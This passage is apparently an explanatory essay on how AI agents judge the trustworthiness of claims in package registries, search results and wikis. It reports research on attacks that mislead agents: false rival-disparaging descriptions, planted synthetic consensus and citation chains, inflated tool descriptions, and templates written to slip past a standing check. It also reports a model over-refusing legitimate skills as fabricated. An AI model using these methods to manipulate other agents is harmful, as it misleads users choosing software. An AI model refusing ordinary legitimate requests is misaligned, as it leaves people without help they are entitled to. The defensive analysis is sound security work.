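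Good behaviour has also become easier to fake. In the EigenTrust simulations, attackers had to supply hundreds of good files to earn a reputation. On a wiki or code-hosting site, they would have had to write hundreds of useful contributions, but a language model can now write many of these, as the agent behind TomWikiAssist did on Wikipedia.

The attack on XZ Utils, a compression tool found in many Linux systems, shows how a patient attacker can exploit a good reputation. An account named Jia Tan began contributing useful changes in 2021, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed the overworked maintainer to accept more help. Jia Tan became a maintainer and in early 2024 released versions containing a backdoor, which a Microsoft engineer discovered by chance within weeks. An attacker with AI agents could try this on a hundred projects at once, since all the accounts would age at the same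 time.

This weakens any score that rewards age or activity, including pre-install checks that block only very new packages. Methods that start from chosen people hold up better, because an attacker still has to persuade someone on a path from those people. But a model can also write the friendly messages used to persuade them, and if a maintainer lets an agent decide whom to vouch for, the attacker can try to fool that agent instead.

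Even an honestly earned reputation may be for knowledge of a different subject. The stranger who commented on the database manual might have written helpful notes about the database for ten years and still not be in a position to know whether someone else has abandoned a package.

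## Who is entitled to make a claim about whom

A speaker has standing to make a claim about a subject if its verified identity entitles it to make that claim. The usual package's maintainers have standing to announce that they have stopped working on it, but the stranger would not, even with a good record and even if the announcement were true.

An agent could ask four separate questions about the comment:

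| Property | Question | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Did this account write the comment? | The host's records or a signature |
| Reputation | Has this account been right before? | Its earlier contributions |
| Standing | May this account speak for the usual package? | The package's list of maintainers |
| Truth | Have the maintainers abandoned the package? | Their plans and recent work |

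Someone's standing to make a claim does not determine whether the claim is true. In the XZ Utils attack, Jia Tan had a genuine account, a good record and, as a maintainer, standing to describe the software, but hid a backdoor in it. The Microsoft engineer who correctly reported the backdoor was not a maintainer.

A source's standing to make a claim is easier to check than the claim's truth. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, point out that nobody can tell whether a package is frozen without knowing its maintainers' intentions, which no registry records. But registries record who publishes each package, so a program can look up whether the publisher making a claim about a package also publishes that package.

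### From "A says s" to s

Computer scientists have long studied this problem with authorisation logics, which are formal languages for deciding whose statements a system should act on. In 1993, Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, separated the question "who is speaking?" from the question "who is trusted?". They write "A says s" when a party A makes a statement s. Nothing about s follows from this alone. The missing premise is "A controls s", which they define as:

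A controls s = (A says s) ⊃ s

The symbol ⊃ means "implies". The statement s can be a command, such as to delete a file, or a fact, such as which public key belongs to C. If s is "the usual package is abandoned", the agent may be able to establish that the stranger says s, but it can conclude s only if the developer accepts that the stranger controls s, which the developer has no reason to do.

One party can also speak for another. *Belief Semantics of Authorization Logic* (2013), which credits "says" and "speaks for" to Lampson and others, gives the example of a printer that accepts a job only if the print server approves it. If the server declares that a user speaks for it, anything the user says counts as the server's statement, so the user can print. This gives the user more authority than printing requires. In the logic of Abadi's team, "speaks for" is transitive, so the user could pass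 the same authority on to someone else.

Later languages made it easier to limit trust to one kind of statement. In an example from *Binder, a Logic-Based Security Language* (DeTreville, 2002), BigCo's personnel department signs a certificate stating that John Smith is an employee. A service that receives the certificate records only that the department said this. The record has no effect until the service adds a rule that trusts the department about who is an employee, and that rule doesn't cover anything else the department says.

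*SecPAL* (Becker, Fournet and Gordon, 2006) added control over delegation. A computing cluster can state that a particular security server "can say" who is a researcher. A zero attached to this phrase stops the server from passing the right on, while an infinity sign allows it. Web certificates have similar limits, but in SecPAL the right to vouch covers a specific kind of fact.

Gurevich and Neeman, in *DKAL*, describe how such a right can pass to someone the reader does not know. Alice wants to download an article, and an online shop called Chux tells her that she may. At this point she knows only that Chux said so. Alice trusts the publisher, Best, about the article because it holds the copyright. She can conclude that she has permission only after Best tells her that Chux may grant download rights.

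These languages need statements in a structured form. *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, 1999) describes a record with separate fields for the issuer, "the entity speaking", and the subject, "the entity being spoken about". The subject there is whoever receives a permission, whereas standing concerns whoever a claim is about. A package description, however, is ordinary prose. The registry records who published it, but an agent may take the text as a fact about the world.

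### A package that calls its rival frozen

Louck and his co-authors tested what happens when a publisher exploits this gap. In their main example, an agent has to add one dependency and finds two suitable packages, connreef and poolwarden. Connreef's latest release is 14 months newer, and connreef has 4.2 million weekly downloads to poolwarden's 61,000. But the agent chooses poolwarden, whose publisher has falsely written in the package's description that it is connreef's successor, that connreef's development is frozen, and that connreef's recent releases are only security fixes for an old version.

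The publisher used its own account, changed only its own entry and gave the agent no instructions, so this is an attack by content. It is simpler than the attack using the comment under the manual because the attacker needs no other site.

The researchers built 24 pairs of this kind, each in three versions that differed in how strongly the registry's data favoured the honest package. Of these 72 pairs, 24 imitated entries on PyPI, 21 on npm, 15 among Go modules and 12 on crates.io, the Rust registry. Without the false sentence, the two main test models made no errors in 180 trials, so the sentence caused the wrong choices.

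The attack's success rate varied widely between models. When asked to call an installation tool, GPT-5.5 named the attacker's package in none of the 72 cases, Claude Opus 5 in 43 and the open model gpt-oss-120b in 58. The researchers recorded the calls without installing anything. In a separate test, 13 models only had to state their choice, and the attack succeeded in 426 of 840 decisions. It succeeded most often against Mistral Nemo, in 63 of 72 cases, and again never succeeded against GPT-5.5, though that model was tested on only 24 cases.

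OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may do better. But Opus 5 chose the attacker's package more often than several much smaller models did, so developers cannot assume that a more capable model will resist the attack.

The attack works best when the user asks for something that no data field reports, such as whether somebody still maintains a package. In a shopping version, the researchers told the model to choose by star rating, which it could read directly, and false claims changed at most 7% of decisions. But when the prompt told a model to choose the package with the more recent release date, also a clear data field, the attack still succeeded in 45 of 72 cases. In one reply, the model quoted both dates correctly and then picked the one with the earlier date because its description called it the successor.

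### Telling the model who is speaking

A valid signature on the attacker's package barely reduced the attack's success, from 72 of 72 cases to 69. In half of the replies, the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim about the competitor.

The researchers then tried to make clear who was making each claim by presenting each description as a quotation from its publisher. They tested this and stronger defenses on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model that the attack had fooled every time. They also measured how often each defense changed the model's choice between real npm packages when there was no attack.

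| What the researchers did | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary choices that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed each description to its publisher | 72 of 72 | 6.2% |
| Also warned that nobody had checked claims about other packages | 51 of 72 | 9.3% |
| Put a note around the suspect sentence, telling the model not to base its choice on it | 3 of 72 | 2.8% |
| Removed the suspect sentence | 0 of 72 | 2.6% |

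When the claim was only attributed, the model repeated who had made it and then reasoned as though it were true. In Binder, a quoted statement has no effect because no rule uses it, but nothing similar prevents a language model from relying on a quotation it has read.

The note around the suspect sentence did much better, but it failed three times. In one of those failures, the model mistook the note for an official warning about the honest package, so the false claim gained authority because it seemed to come from the registry.

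A model may also be influenced by a claim it has explicitly rejected. In an example from *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026), a model ranking skincare products described a planted search result as fabricated and wrote that it would ignore that result. The product the result favoured still rose three places. One example doesn't show how common this is, but it is a reason to withhold suspect claims from the model instead of labelling them as suspect.

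### Why other checks admit the claim

Louck and colleagues read twelve published defences for agents and sorted them by what they check. Origin defences check where a piece of text came from, influence defences check how much it affected the decision, and alignment defences check whether the resulting action serves the user's goal. The researchers argue that each kind can perform its own check correctly and still let a false claim through.

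The claim's origin is genuine, since the registry delivered a real publisher's description of its own package. A stricter rule about origin runs into a dilemma. The user has asked for a suitable package without naming one, so the name must come from the catalogue. The harness then has two options:

1. It accepts only package names that the user supplied. The agent cannot do the task.
2. It accepts names from the catalogue. The attacker's package qualifies, because it is in the catalogue.

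Influence is no better a guide, because catalogue text is supposed to influence the choice. AttriGuard, a defence that looks for undue influence, deliberately allows a web page to determine an action when the user has asked for that. AttriGuard gives the example of an agent told to email Alice if a page is in English and Bob otherwise. A description that persuades an agent to choose one package over another influences it in the same way, whether the description is true or false.

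Alignment checks usually look for instructions that conflict with the user's goal. The false sentence contains no instruction. It gives the agent wrong information, which the agent then uses to pursue the user's own goal of installing a maintained package.

This explains why the attack gets past these defences, but it does not make them redundant. A publisher could just as easily put a command in a description, and a check on standing alone would not be designed to stop that. The researchers also describe their four categories as a map of existing work and do not claim to prove that no other kind of check is possible.

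### The admissibility rule

Their own check breaks a description into claims, each with four parts:

- *s* is the speaker, according to the registry's records.
- *u* is the subject, meaning the package that the claim is about.
- *p* is the property that the speaker attributes to it, such as its maintenance status.
- *v* is the value of that property, such as "frozen".

A claim is admissible if and only if *s* = *u* or *s* belongs to AUTHORITY(*p*), the set of parties that the platform has designated to make claims about property *p*. Admissibility does not depend on the value *v*, since the rule does not test whether the claim is true.

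| Claim | Speaker (*s*) | Subject (*u*) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poolwarden manages connections | poolwarden | poolwarden | Admissible, because *s* = *u* |
| Connreef is frozen | poolwarden | connreef | Inadmissible |
| Connreef is deprecated, in the registry's own data field | The registry | connreef | Admissible, because the registry has authority over that field |

In the second row, poolwarden and connreef have different publishers, and nobody has designated poolwarden's publisher to report on other packages' maintenance. The verdict would be the same even if connreef really were frozen.

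The rule needs only a lookup and a comparison once a language model has found the claims, but the model can misread the text. The researchers used the open model GLM-5.3 for this and kept it separate from the agent that chose the package. If the check flags a claim about a competing package, the harness removes the sentence and lets the agent decide again.

The check flagged six of 645 pairs of real entries from npm and Amazon product listings, or 0.9%, in a test of how often it would affect honest publishers. Three of the five flagged npm descriptions mentioned another package. The publisher of neo-async, for example, calls it a faster replacement for async. Removing the text of any of the five did not change which package the agent chose.

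The researchers then compared defences on the 131 attacks that had succeeded against two models, and on 348 choices between real npm packages:

| Defence | Attacks stopped, of 131 | Ordinary choices changed, of 348 |
|---|---|---|
| Check standing and remove flagged sentences | 130 | 0 |
| Delete every description | 131 | 40 |
| AttriGuard (influence) | 7 | 24 |
| CaMeL with a strict policy (origin) | 131 | 348 |
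| CaMeL with a permissive policy (origin) | 0 | 0 |

The two CaMeL rows show the catalogue dilemma in practice. CaMeL, which tracks where each value came from, refused every task in one row and stopped no attacks in the other. The comparison favours the standing check because the researchers designed it for this attack. They also had to write CaMeL's policies themselves, because it comes with none for package registries.

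Other results suggest that the check would be less reliable in practice. A second model checked 600 of the real pairs for claims and flagged four, while GLM-5.3 flagged six, and both models flagged only two of the same pairs. The overall rate may therefore be more reliable than any single verdict. On the 13-model panel, the attack had worked in 426 cases, and the agent still chose the attacker's package in 44 of them after the researchers removed the false sentence. Some of these were probably ordinary mistakes, since 28 such choices remained even after the researchers deleted the whole description.

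The researchers also created the attacks themselves. As further evidence, they report that the check flagged 89 of 90 shopping scenarios from "another group", but their reference list credits those scenarios to the same three people. An outside test would be more convincing.

### An attacker who knows the rule

The researchers gave a language model the details of the standing check and a simpler pattern-matching check, and asked it to get around both. It wrote 30 templates for misleading descriptions, and 27 of them passed both checks every time. But when the researchers tried 29 of the templates on an agent, the templates changed only 6 of 348 decisions. The wording that passed the checks was mostly too vague to persuade the agent.

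Three simpler ways of disguising the claim also failed. Attributing it to an unnamed third party left it 94% as persuasive, but the check flagged it in all 72 cases because the publisher was still repeating it. Splitting the claim across two sentences did not get it past the check either. Phrasing it as a question got it past the check in three cases but did not persuade the agent in any of them.

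This is encouraging, but the attack and the check both used GLM-5.3, and a different model or a patient person might find better wording. An attacker can also avoid the rule by making false claims only about their own package.

### Honest outsiders and designated authorities

A rule that removes statements without checking whether they are true will also remove true ones. For example, an honest publisher may have measured that its package runs faster than a competitor's, and a developer choosing between the two would want to know. Louck and colleagues accept this loss and note that it was small in their sample.

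They consider security warnings a more serious problem. Someone who discovers that another package contains malware has no standing to say so unless the platform has designated them. The researchers warn that a registry that neglects this step "will suppress legitimate warnings". They suggest that different parties should have authority over different properties:

- The registry decides whether to mark a package as deprecated.
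- The owner of the original project decides which package succeeds it.
- Recognised security teams and the bodies that issue vulnerability identifiers publish security warnings.

In their scheme the platform would choose these authorities and publish the list. They leave open who would settle disputes and how lists from different registries would work together. A fixed list would also exclude someone like the engineer who found the XZ backdoor, at least until a designated team confirmed the discovery.

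The older logics leave this choice to whoever relies on the statement. In SecPAL's example, the cluster's own policy specifies who may identify someone as a researcher. Ellison relays a related argument by the cryptographer Ron Rivest that whoever accepts a certificate takes the risk, so they should decide how much assurance they need that it is still valid. A developer could likewise add a trusted security firm to the registry's list, although few developers would want to maintain such a list for every property.

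On the manual page, the database's maintainers recommend the usual package, which belongs to someone else. Read strictly, *s* = *u* would rule out their recommendation along with the stranger's comment. To allow it, the developer would have to designate the maintainers as authorities on which packages work with their database. That would be reasonable, but it would not entitle the maintainers to announce that the usual package is abandoned.

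The agent could treat an inadmissible claim as a lead and look for a statement from someone with standing. This works less well for a true claim that a project has been abandoned, because the people who abandon one often don't announce it. The agent would then have only indirect evidence, such as unanswered bug reports.

### Wikis and ambiguous names

The rule needs a verified speaker for each claim. A registry has one publisher account for each entry. On a wiki, a harness could work out who wrote each sentence from the page's history, as WikiTrust did, but the rule would still suit a wiki poorly. Encyclopedia editors mostly write about subjects other than themselves, so applying *s* = *u* would remove most of the encyclopedia. It would keep what people wrote about themselves, which Wikipedia discourages because they have an interest in the result.

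The same problem arises with newspapers, product reviews and forums, where readers often want the opinion of someone independent of the subject. Standing works best in catalogues, where sellers describe their own products and gain from criticising their competitors. Louck and colleagues limit their proposal to such settings.

Even in a catalogue, the check has to work out which package a claim is about, and the researchers call this the weakest part of their system. Two of the five npm flags were mistakes of this kind. In one, the check matched the word "limit" inside the package name @size-limit/file. A project may also have different names on different registries, so a claim about it matches no single entry.

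An attacker who controlled a confusing package name could also mislead developers without breaking the rule. For example, the owner of the obsolete package sklearn may make any claim about sklearn, but many developers would think the claim referred to scikit-learn.

### False claims about oneself

Louck and colleagues concede that two published kinds of attack fall outside their rule. One plants a false standard for choosing. For example, a publisher could write that a database library is safe only if it has no dependencies, knowing that the competing package has several. This claim is about libraries in general, so the rule has no particular subject to compare with the publisher.

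The other is a false claim about the attacker's own product, which the rule always allows. ToolHijacker works this way, and the researchers call it the strongest published attack of this type. The one attack that survived in their comparison also contained a second sentence in which the publisher praised its own package.

Such claims can do a lot of damage without mentioning a competitor. *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) built two markets of ten tools each from real tools that collect data from Amazon and Instagram. An AI agent that knew what each tool could do wrote its description, with the sole goal of getting the tool chosen more often. Other agents, Claude Code with Opus 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, chose tools from these descriptions to answer questions. The researchers had already run every tool on every question, so they knew which choices would succeed.

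All five models that acted as sellers eventually wrote descriptions promising data that the tools usually failed to return. With four of them, the buyers still mostly chose capable tools. With the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the sellers copied one another's promises until the buyers could hardly tell the tools apart. The buyers' success rate fell from 89% to about 30% for Amazon, where choosing at random would have achieved 28%, and from 77% to 40% for Instagram.

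The experiment made honest tools hard to recognise, because buyers saw no names or usage figures and could not try a tool before choosing it. But the false promises were all about the sellers' own tools, so checking whether a seller was entitled to make the claim would not have filtered them out. A buyer could have caught them by running the tool on a question with a known answer, or by consulting someone other than the seller.

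## Agreement among sources that are not independent

Consulting another source helps only if that source could have disagreed. Suppose the agent in the web-shop example wants to confirm that the maintainers have abandoned the usual package, and finds the same statement in a blog post and a forum thread. If the blogger and the forum user each examined the project, their agreement is good evidence. If both repeated the stranger's comment, they would have agreed whether or not it was true, so the agent has learned nothing new.

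### Three reports or one

Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability in light of evidence, shows how much this matters. Suppose the agent starts with a 10% probability that the package is abandoned, which means odds of 1 to 9. Each report is four times likelier to appear if the claim is true than if it is false, so each independent report multiplies the odds by four:

1/9 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64/9, a probability of 64/73, or about 88%

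If two of the three reports are copies of the other one, the agent may multiply only once:

1/9 × 4 = 4/9, a probability of 4/13, or about 31%

An agent that mistakes copies for independent reports would therefore be fairly confident of a claim that is probably false.

Usually the agent cannot be sure whether its sources are independent. The table assumes that an independent source makes the claim 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. The middle column assumes a 10% chance that all the reports come from a single source.

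| Agreeing reports | All independent | 10% chance that all are copies | All copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| 3 | 88% | 69% | 31% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 50% | 31% |

In the middle column, ten reports are less convincing than three because perfect agreement among ten sources is a sign of copying. Ten independent sources of this quality would all make a true claim only about 11% of the time.

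Sources can also be independent on one claim but not on another. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) note in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* that two articles may rely on the same measurement for one claim but have separate evidence for another.

### Errors that return as citations

In circular sourcing, a claim appears to gain support from publications that copied it. In 2008, a student edited Wikipedia to say that the coati, a relative of the raccoon, was also known as the "Brazilian aardvark", a nickname the student had invented. Several British newspapers later used the name, as did books from two university presses. A reader who counted these publications would have found plenty of support for the nickname, even though it all came from one student.

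Such errors are hard to remove once a respected outlet has repeated them. In 2009, someone added a false release year, 1991, to Wikipedia's article on the Casio F-91W watch, and the BBC repeated it two years later. Primary sources confirmed that the watch came out in 1989, but the BBC article seemed to support the false date, and Wikipedia normally treats the BBC as reliable. Editors restored the correct year only after an American television station covered the mix-up in 2019, which gave them a source to cite.

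AI systems have added new routes for copying. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation by Citing Grokipedia* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Gemini had begun citing Grokipedia, xAI's model-written encyclopedia. The OECD entry's summary is labelled "AI generated". heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* adds that Grokipedia's content had also appeared in Claude's answers.

A chatbot that finds the same statement in Wikipedia and Grokipedia may have found only one source. In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) found that much of Grokipedia's content shortly after launch was highly derivative of Wikipedia. Other researchers found that about a third of its entries closely resembled Wikipedia's and that the rest were substantially rewritten. A rewritten entry can still derive from Wikipedia, but the shared origin can be harder to detect.

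Grokipedia has also begun to cite itself. Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert collected data in September 2026 for a later version of their paper *Epistemic Substitution* (2025). They compared 1,000 pairs of Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles and found 269 citations of Grokipedia in 29 of its articles. These were only about 0.1% of Grokipedia's citations, but an earlier sample of 69 articles had none. User-generated content made up 4.9 times as large a share of Grokipedia's citations as of Wikipedia's. A stranger's forum post could therefore support a Grokipedia article, which a chatbot could then cite as an encyclopedia.

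Mistakes in Grokipedia can also last a long time. According to Techdirt, a Lawfare investigation found in summer 2026 that the site had basically stopped accepting updates in April. Reviews have since resumed, according to Monakhova's report for the Russian site RB.RU. However, ignoring Grokipedia altogether would mean missing some useful details. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, also credits it with finding details in obscure corners of the internet.

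Chatbots' other sources may be less varied than they look. *RAG Collapse* (2026) used a classifier to estimate that 38.9% of the pages ChatGPT cited in January 2026 were AI-generated, rising to 42.7% in June. Classifiers make mistakes, and an AI-generated page can be accurate. But models tend to make some of the same errors, such as the 104 package names that all five of Churilov's models invented. Two pages from different models could therefore agree on something false even if neither copied the other.

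Sites can also hide who runs them. In September 2026, the ratings company NewsGuard tested seven chatbots on questions about American elections. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one partisan site that looked like a local newspaper, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. NewsGuard sells labels for news sources, so it has an interest in the result. If one political network runs several such sites, their agreement is no stronger evidence than a single report.

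### Planting agreement in search results

Chen and colleagues tested whether an attacker could create such agreement. In SearchGEO, their test of planted search results described earlier, they ran each of 13 models on 308 cases. These consisted of 44 questions, each in six attacked versions and one clean version. An attack succeeded if the model recommended the attacker's product or service.

Three kinds of attack relied on the apparent quality or number of sources:

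- **Forged authority:** one page poses as the work of an institution.
- **Synthetic consensus:** an institutional page, a news article and a forum post agree without mentioning one another.
- **Citation chain:** a review cites an institutional page, and a forum post cites both.

| Attack | Average of 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
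| Forged authority | 14.2% | 27.3% | 22.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Synthetic consensus | 24.8% | 72.7% | 34.1% | 2.3% | 0% |
| Citation chain | 37.2% | 65.9% | 61.4% | 2.3% | 0% |

The other three attacks, which used hidden text or misleading search extracts, each succeeded less than 3% of the time on average.

The citation chain should have been less convincing than the synthetic consensus, because its pages openly depend on one another. If the review and the forum post have no evidence of their own, the chain provides only as much evidence as a single report. But it worked at least as well as the consensus on all ten models from companies other than Google. The models seem to have counted the citations as extra support, when they should have treated them as a sign that the pages were not independent.

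The researchers then varied the number of planted results on Gemini 3 Flash. The attack succeeded 39% of the time with one distinct source in the synthetic consensus, 55% with two and 77% with three, while repeating the same institutional page made almost no difference. Discounting an exact copy is sensible, but an attacker can avoid the discount by having a language model write three different pages.

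Failed attacks could still influence the answer. In 15% of failed citation chains, the answer moved at least 0.3 toward the attacker's claim on a scale from 0 to 1. Models also overestimated the credibility of their manipulated answers. On questions about consumer technology, they gave these answers an average credibility score of 0.61, while a separate judge that did not know about the attack gave them 0.30.

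The most resistant models avoided the attacks in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged the planted results as possibly coordinated and answered from the other results. GPT-5.4-mini searched little, and the researchers suspect that it relied on what it had learned in training. DeepSeek V4 Pro searched most, averaging 4.9 searches per case, yet attacks on it succeeded 9.1% of the time. Extra searches offer little protection if they return more of the attacker's pages.

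These rates all apply only when the planted pages have already reached the top results. A real attacker could post agreeing comments from several accounts on forum pages that already rank, instead of getting three new pages to rank, but SearchGEO did not test this.

GPT-5.4-mini wrote the attack pages, judged the answers and was itself tested. The researchers checked a sample of its judgements against Claude Opus 4.7's and found complete agreement, but did not repeat the full evaluation with another judge.

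### Schlichtkrull's case for fact-checking

Schlichtkrull argues that agents should treat claims as human fact-checkers do. An agent that nothing could persuade would have no use for a search engine, so it needs a way to decide which claims should persuade it. Because wording is a poor guide to truth, the agent needs evidence from outside the document, which Schlichtkrull proposes to gather and use in five steps:

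1. Choose which claims to check, because checking everything would cost too much.
2. Search for evidence that supports or contradicts them.
3. Examine how reliable each source is.
4. Decide what to believe, including when the evidence is missing or contradictory.
5. Explain the decision to the user.

In the web-shop example, the agent could check the usual package's release history, which probably depends on whether the maintainers have abandoned it. Suppose a release in the past month is 30 times as likely for a maintained package as for an abandoned one. If the agent finds such a release, the probability of abandonment falls from 31% to about 1.5% when the three reports are copied. If the reports had been independent, it would fall from 88% to about 19%.

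Schlichtkrull tested the value of outside evidence on the 60 misleading documents described earlier, by giving the models a sentence refuting the document, a critical note about its source, or both. Averaged over the 19 models, the results were:

| Information the model received | Misleading documents it passed on |
|---|---|
| Document only | 88% |
| Refutation | 39% |
| Note about the source | 15% |
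| Both | 5% |

These results show that models can use good evidence, but not that they can find it. Schlichtkrull supplied the refutations and notes, and they were always right. By contrast, the best automated fact-checking systems at the time correctly judged only 60% to 65% of real-world claims. Attackers can also plant false evidence where a fact-checker will look for it, so the evidence it finds may not be independent of the claim it is checking.

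The test also contained no trustworthy documents, so a model that rejected everything would have got a perfect score. Llama 3.1 8B relayed 78% of the documents without help and only 3% after being given a refutation. The drop might reflect good judgement or a tendency to reject anything that someone has questioned.

### Knowing which source is better

Schlichtkrull's proposal works only if a model acts on what it learns about a source. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested this by giving 13 models invented scenarios in which two sources disagreed. One source had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. They asked each model which source had the better record and, separately, which claim it supported. They then swapped the records and measured how much the models' choices changed.

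| Model | Identified the better source | Effect of swapping the records | Effect of separate rather than shared evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 0.7 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88 points | 27 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points | 55 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points | 70 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points | 0.4 points |

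A careful reader who knew only the sources' track records would side with the source that had the better one, and would switch if the records were swapped. GPT-6 Sol always did this. Qwen3.8-27B could identify the better source but did not use that information when choosing. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

The last column shows how much a model's choices depended on whether reports came from separate observations or a single one. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 were the most sensitive to this difference. GPT-6 Sol hardly reacted to it in these scenarios, but its choices shifted by 42 points in another test, where two speakers passed on either the same observation or separate ones. A model that takes independence into account in one situation may therefore neglect it in another.

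A written rule can help. Adding a general principle for weighing evidence increased the effect of track records by 39 and 47 points in two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, but barely increased it in a smaller one. The scenarios stated each source's record and who had relied on whom. Web pages rarely include this information, so an agent would first have to work it out.

Asking a model to judge its sources without help may achieve little. In a preliminary test, *ConflictScore* (2026) had a model rate the trustworthiness of the documents it had retrieved before revising its answers to questions about common misconceptions. This raised gpt-oss-20b's score only from 85.03 to 85.19. Nobody had planted false documents there, so there may have been little to gain.

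Features other than credibility also affect which text a model favours. Schuster and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models favoured passages that were more relevant to the question, and passages that a language model had written. An attacker can produce text with both features by having a model write a page that answers the exact question an agent is likely to ask.

Repetition can also outweigh credibility. Schuster's team found that the models preferred government agencies to social media users, but all 13 favoured the user's version when the user's table of facts appeared twice under the same username. The models mostly stayed with the government when two users' names appeared above a single table, so they were apparently responding to how often the text appeared rather than how many people supported it.

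This seems to contradict Chen's finding that repeating a page made almost no difference. Chen's team ran that test only on Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote full answers based on ten search results, whereas Schuster's older open models had to pick an answer immediately. The effect of repetition may therefore depend on the model or the task. In one small model, Schuster's team cut the effect by up to 79% with extra training and a prompt about credibility, while keeping most of the original preference for better sources. A prompt warning against repetition helped less.

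The way a harness divides text can create a similar effect. Liu and colleagues gave four small open models the same 160 words as either one record or four. Splitting a single source into four records shifted the models 10 to 33 percentage points toward the answer it supported. Merging four sources into one record reduced their influence by 9 to 32 points. A harness that cuts a long page into several search results could therefore give the page's author extra weight, even without an attacker.

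Grouping texts by origin would correct this, but it requires knowing the origins. Liu and colleagues prove that no method can always recover them from the text alone, because the same words could come from one source or from several. Similar wording is a useful clue of a shared origin, but an attacker can rewrite copied text, and two honest observers may describe the same event in nearly identical words.

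### The cost of rejecting too much

A model can resist every planted recommendation by rejecting legitimate ones as well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack in SearchGEO, but in the test on OpenClaw skills it gave no useful answers in the ten scenarios without an attack. In eight of them, it dismissed OpenClaw or its skills as fabricated or unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten usefully.

The GPT models made the opposite mistake when the researchers planted pages that agreed with each other about skills that did not exist. In 18 attacks across OpenClaw, Anthropic's skills and a third agent, Hermes, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 fabricated skills, GPT-5.5 accepted 16 and Claude accepted none. GPT-5.4-mini had resisted nearly all the attacks in the main test. If it did so by relying on its training, it may have known too little about newer products to do the same here.

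Claude's caution depended partly on what the skill would do. In four scenarios, the researchers replaced a risky action with a read-only one, such as summarising flight prices instead of booking a flight. Claude then stopped dismissing OpenClaw, though it still failed to give a useful answer in three of the four. It also made no false rejections in three clean tests on Hermes and eight on ordinary developer tools. The samples are small, but they suggest the problem was specific to OpenClaw rather than a general refusal to recommend software.

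Attackers can also benefit from excessive caution. Someone who fills a category with fake products might lead a wary agent to reject the genuine ones too. A company could hurt a competitor this way even if no one chose its own product.

How cautious a model should be depends on how common malicious skills are. Suppose 15 of every 100 skills are malicious, which is within the range DTI cites. A model that rejected every malicious skill and 80% of legitimate ones would wrongly block 68 skills. A model that accepted every legitimate skill and 17 of every 18 malicious ones would let through about 14 malicious skills. The cautious model is better if one malicious skill does more harm than about five wrongful refusals, which is likely if the agent handles passwords or payroll.

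If only one skill in 1,000 were malicious, the cautious model would block about 800 legitimate skills to stop one bad one. Its caution would then be justified only if a malicious skill did at least roughly 850 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal.

Rejecting true warnings can also do harm. If the maintainers really had abandoned the usual package, an agent that dismissed outsiders' reports as possible copies of one another would add an unmaintained library to the web shop.

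## Keeping track of origin inside the agent

To judge whether two reports share an origin, an agent must be able to tell, when it acts, where each one came from. When the agent in the web-shop example fetches the manual page, the harness at least has the address. But the agent may then summarise the page, save a note about it and install a package days later, when only the note is left. Each of these steps has to preserve the text's provenance, the record of where it came from and who has changed it since.

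A harness can store part of that record in integrity labels, which limit a text's influence. Ordinary program code attaches and compares the labels, so the wording of a comment cannot change them.

### Labels that only go down

In 1977 Kenneth Biba, a researcher at the MITRE Corporation, worked out rules for such labels. Military computers already used labels to keep secrets from people without clearance. Biba used them for the opposite problem, keeping unreliable data away from things that people depend on. Under one of Biba's policies, a program that reads low-integrity data drops to that level, and so does whatever it writes afterwards. For an agent's text, the rule becomes:

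Label of a derived text = the lowest label among its inputs

A summary of nine trusted pages and one untrusted page is therefore untrusted, even if that page had no effect on the summary. The rule is strict, but a program can apply it without understanding the text.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the rule to agents using two labels, trusted and untrusted. It also describes a more detailed version, in which a label lists everyone who may have written the text, and combining two texts merges their lists. A summary of the whole manual page would then carry the label {maintainers, stranger}, and the developer could decide whose writing may influence an installation.

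If labels could only go down, a busy system would soon have little trusted data left. In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson described how businesses avoid this problem in accounting. Outside data, such as an order a clerk types in, enters the books only through a certified procedure, which either turns it into a valid record or rejects it. Clark and Wilson also barred anyone who certifies a procedure from running it. For agents, the equivalent is a label upgrade (called endorsement in the security literature), which raises a label after a check.

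### The manual page, labelled in two ways

Suppose the developer's policy lets the agent install a package only if everything that influenced the choice is trusted. The developer trusts the maintainers to name a library for their own database. The harness can give the whole page one label based on its host, or it can label the maintainers' text and the stranger's comment separately, based on who wrote them.

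| Step | Labels by host | Labels by contributor |
|---|---|---|
| Read the page | All of it trusted | Maintainers' text trusted, comment untrusted |
| Summarise the whole page | Trusted | Untrusted, because the comment is an input |
| Save the summary in memory | Trusted | Untrusted |
| Install the substitute because of the summary | Allowed | Blocked |
| Install the usual package because of the summary | Allowed | Blocked |

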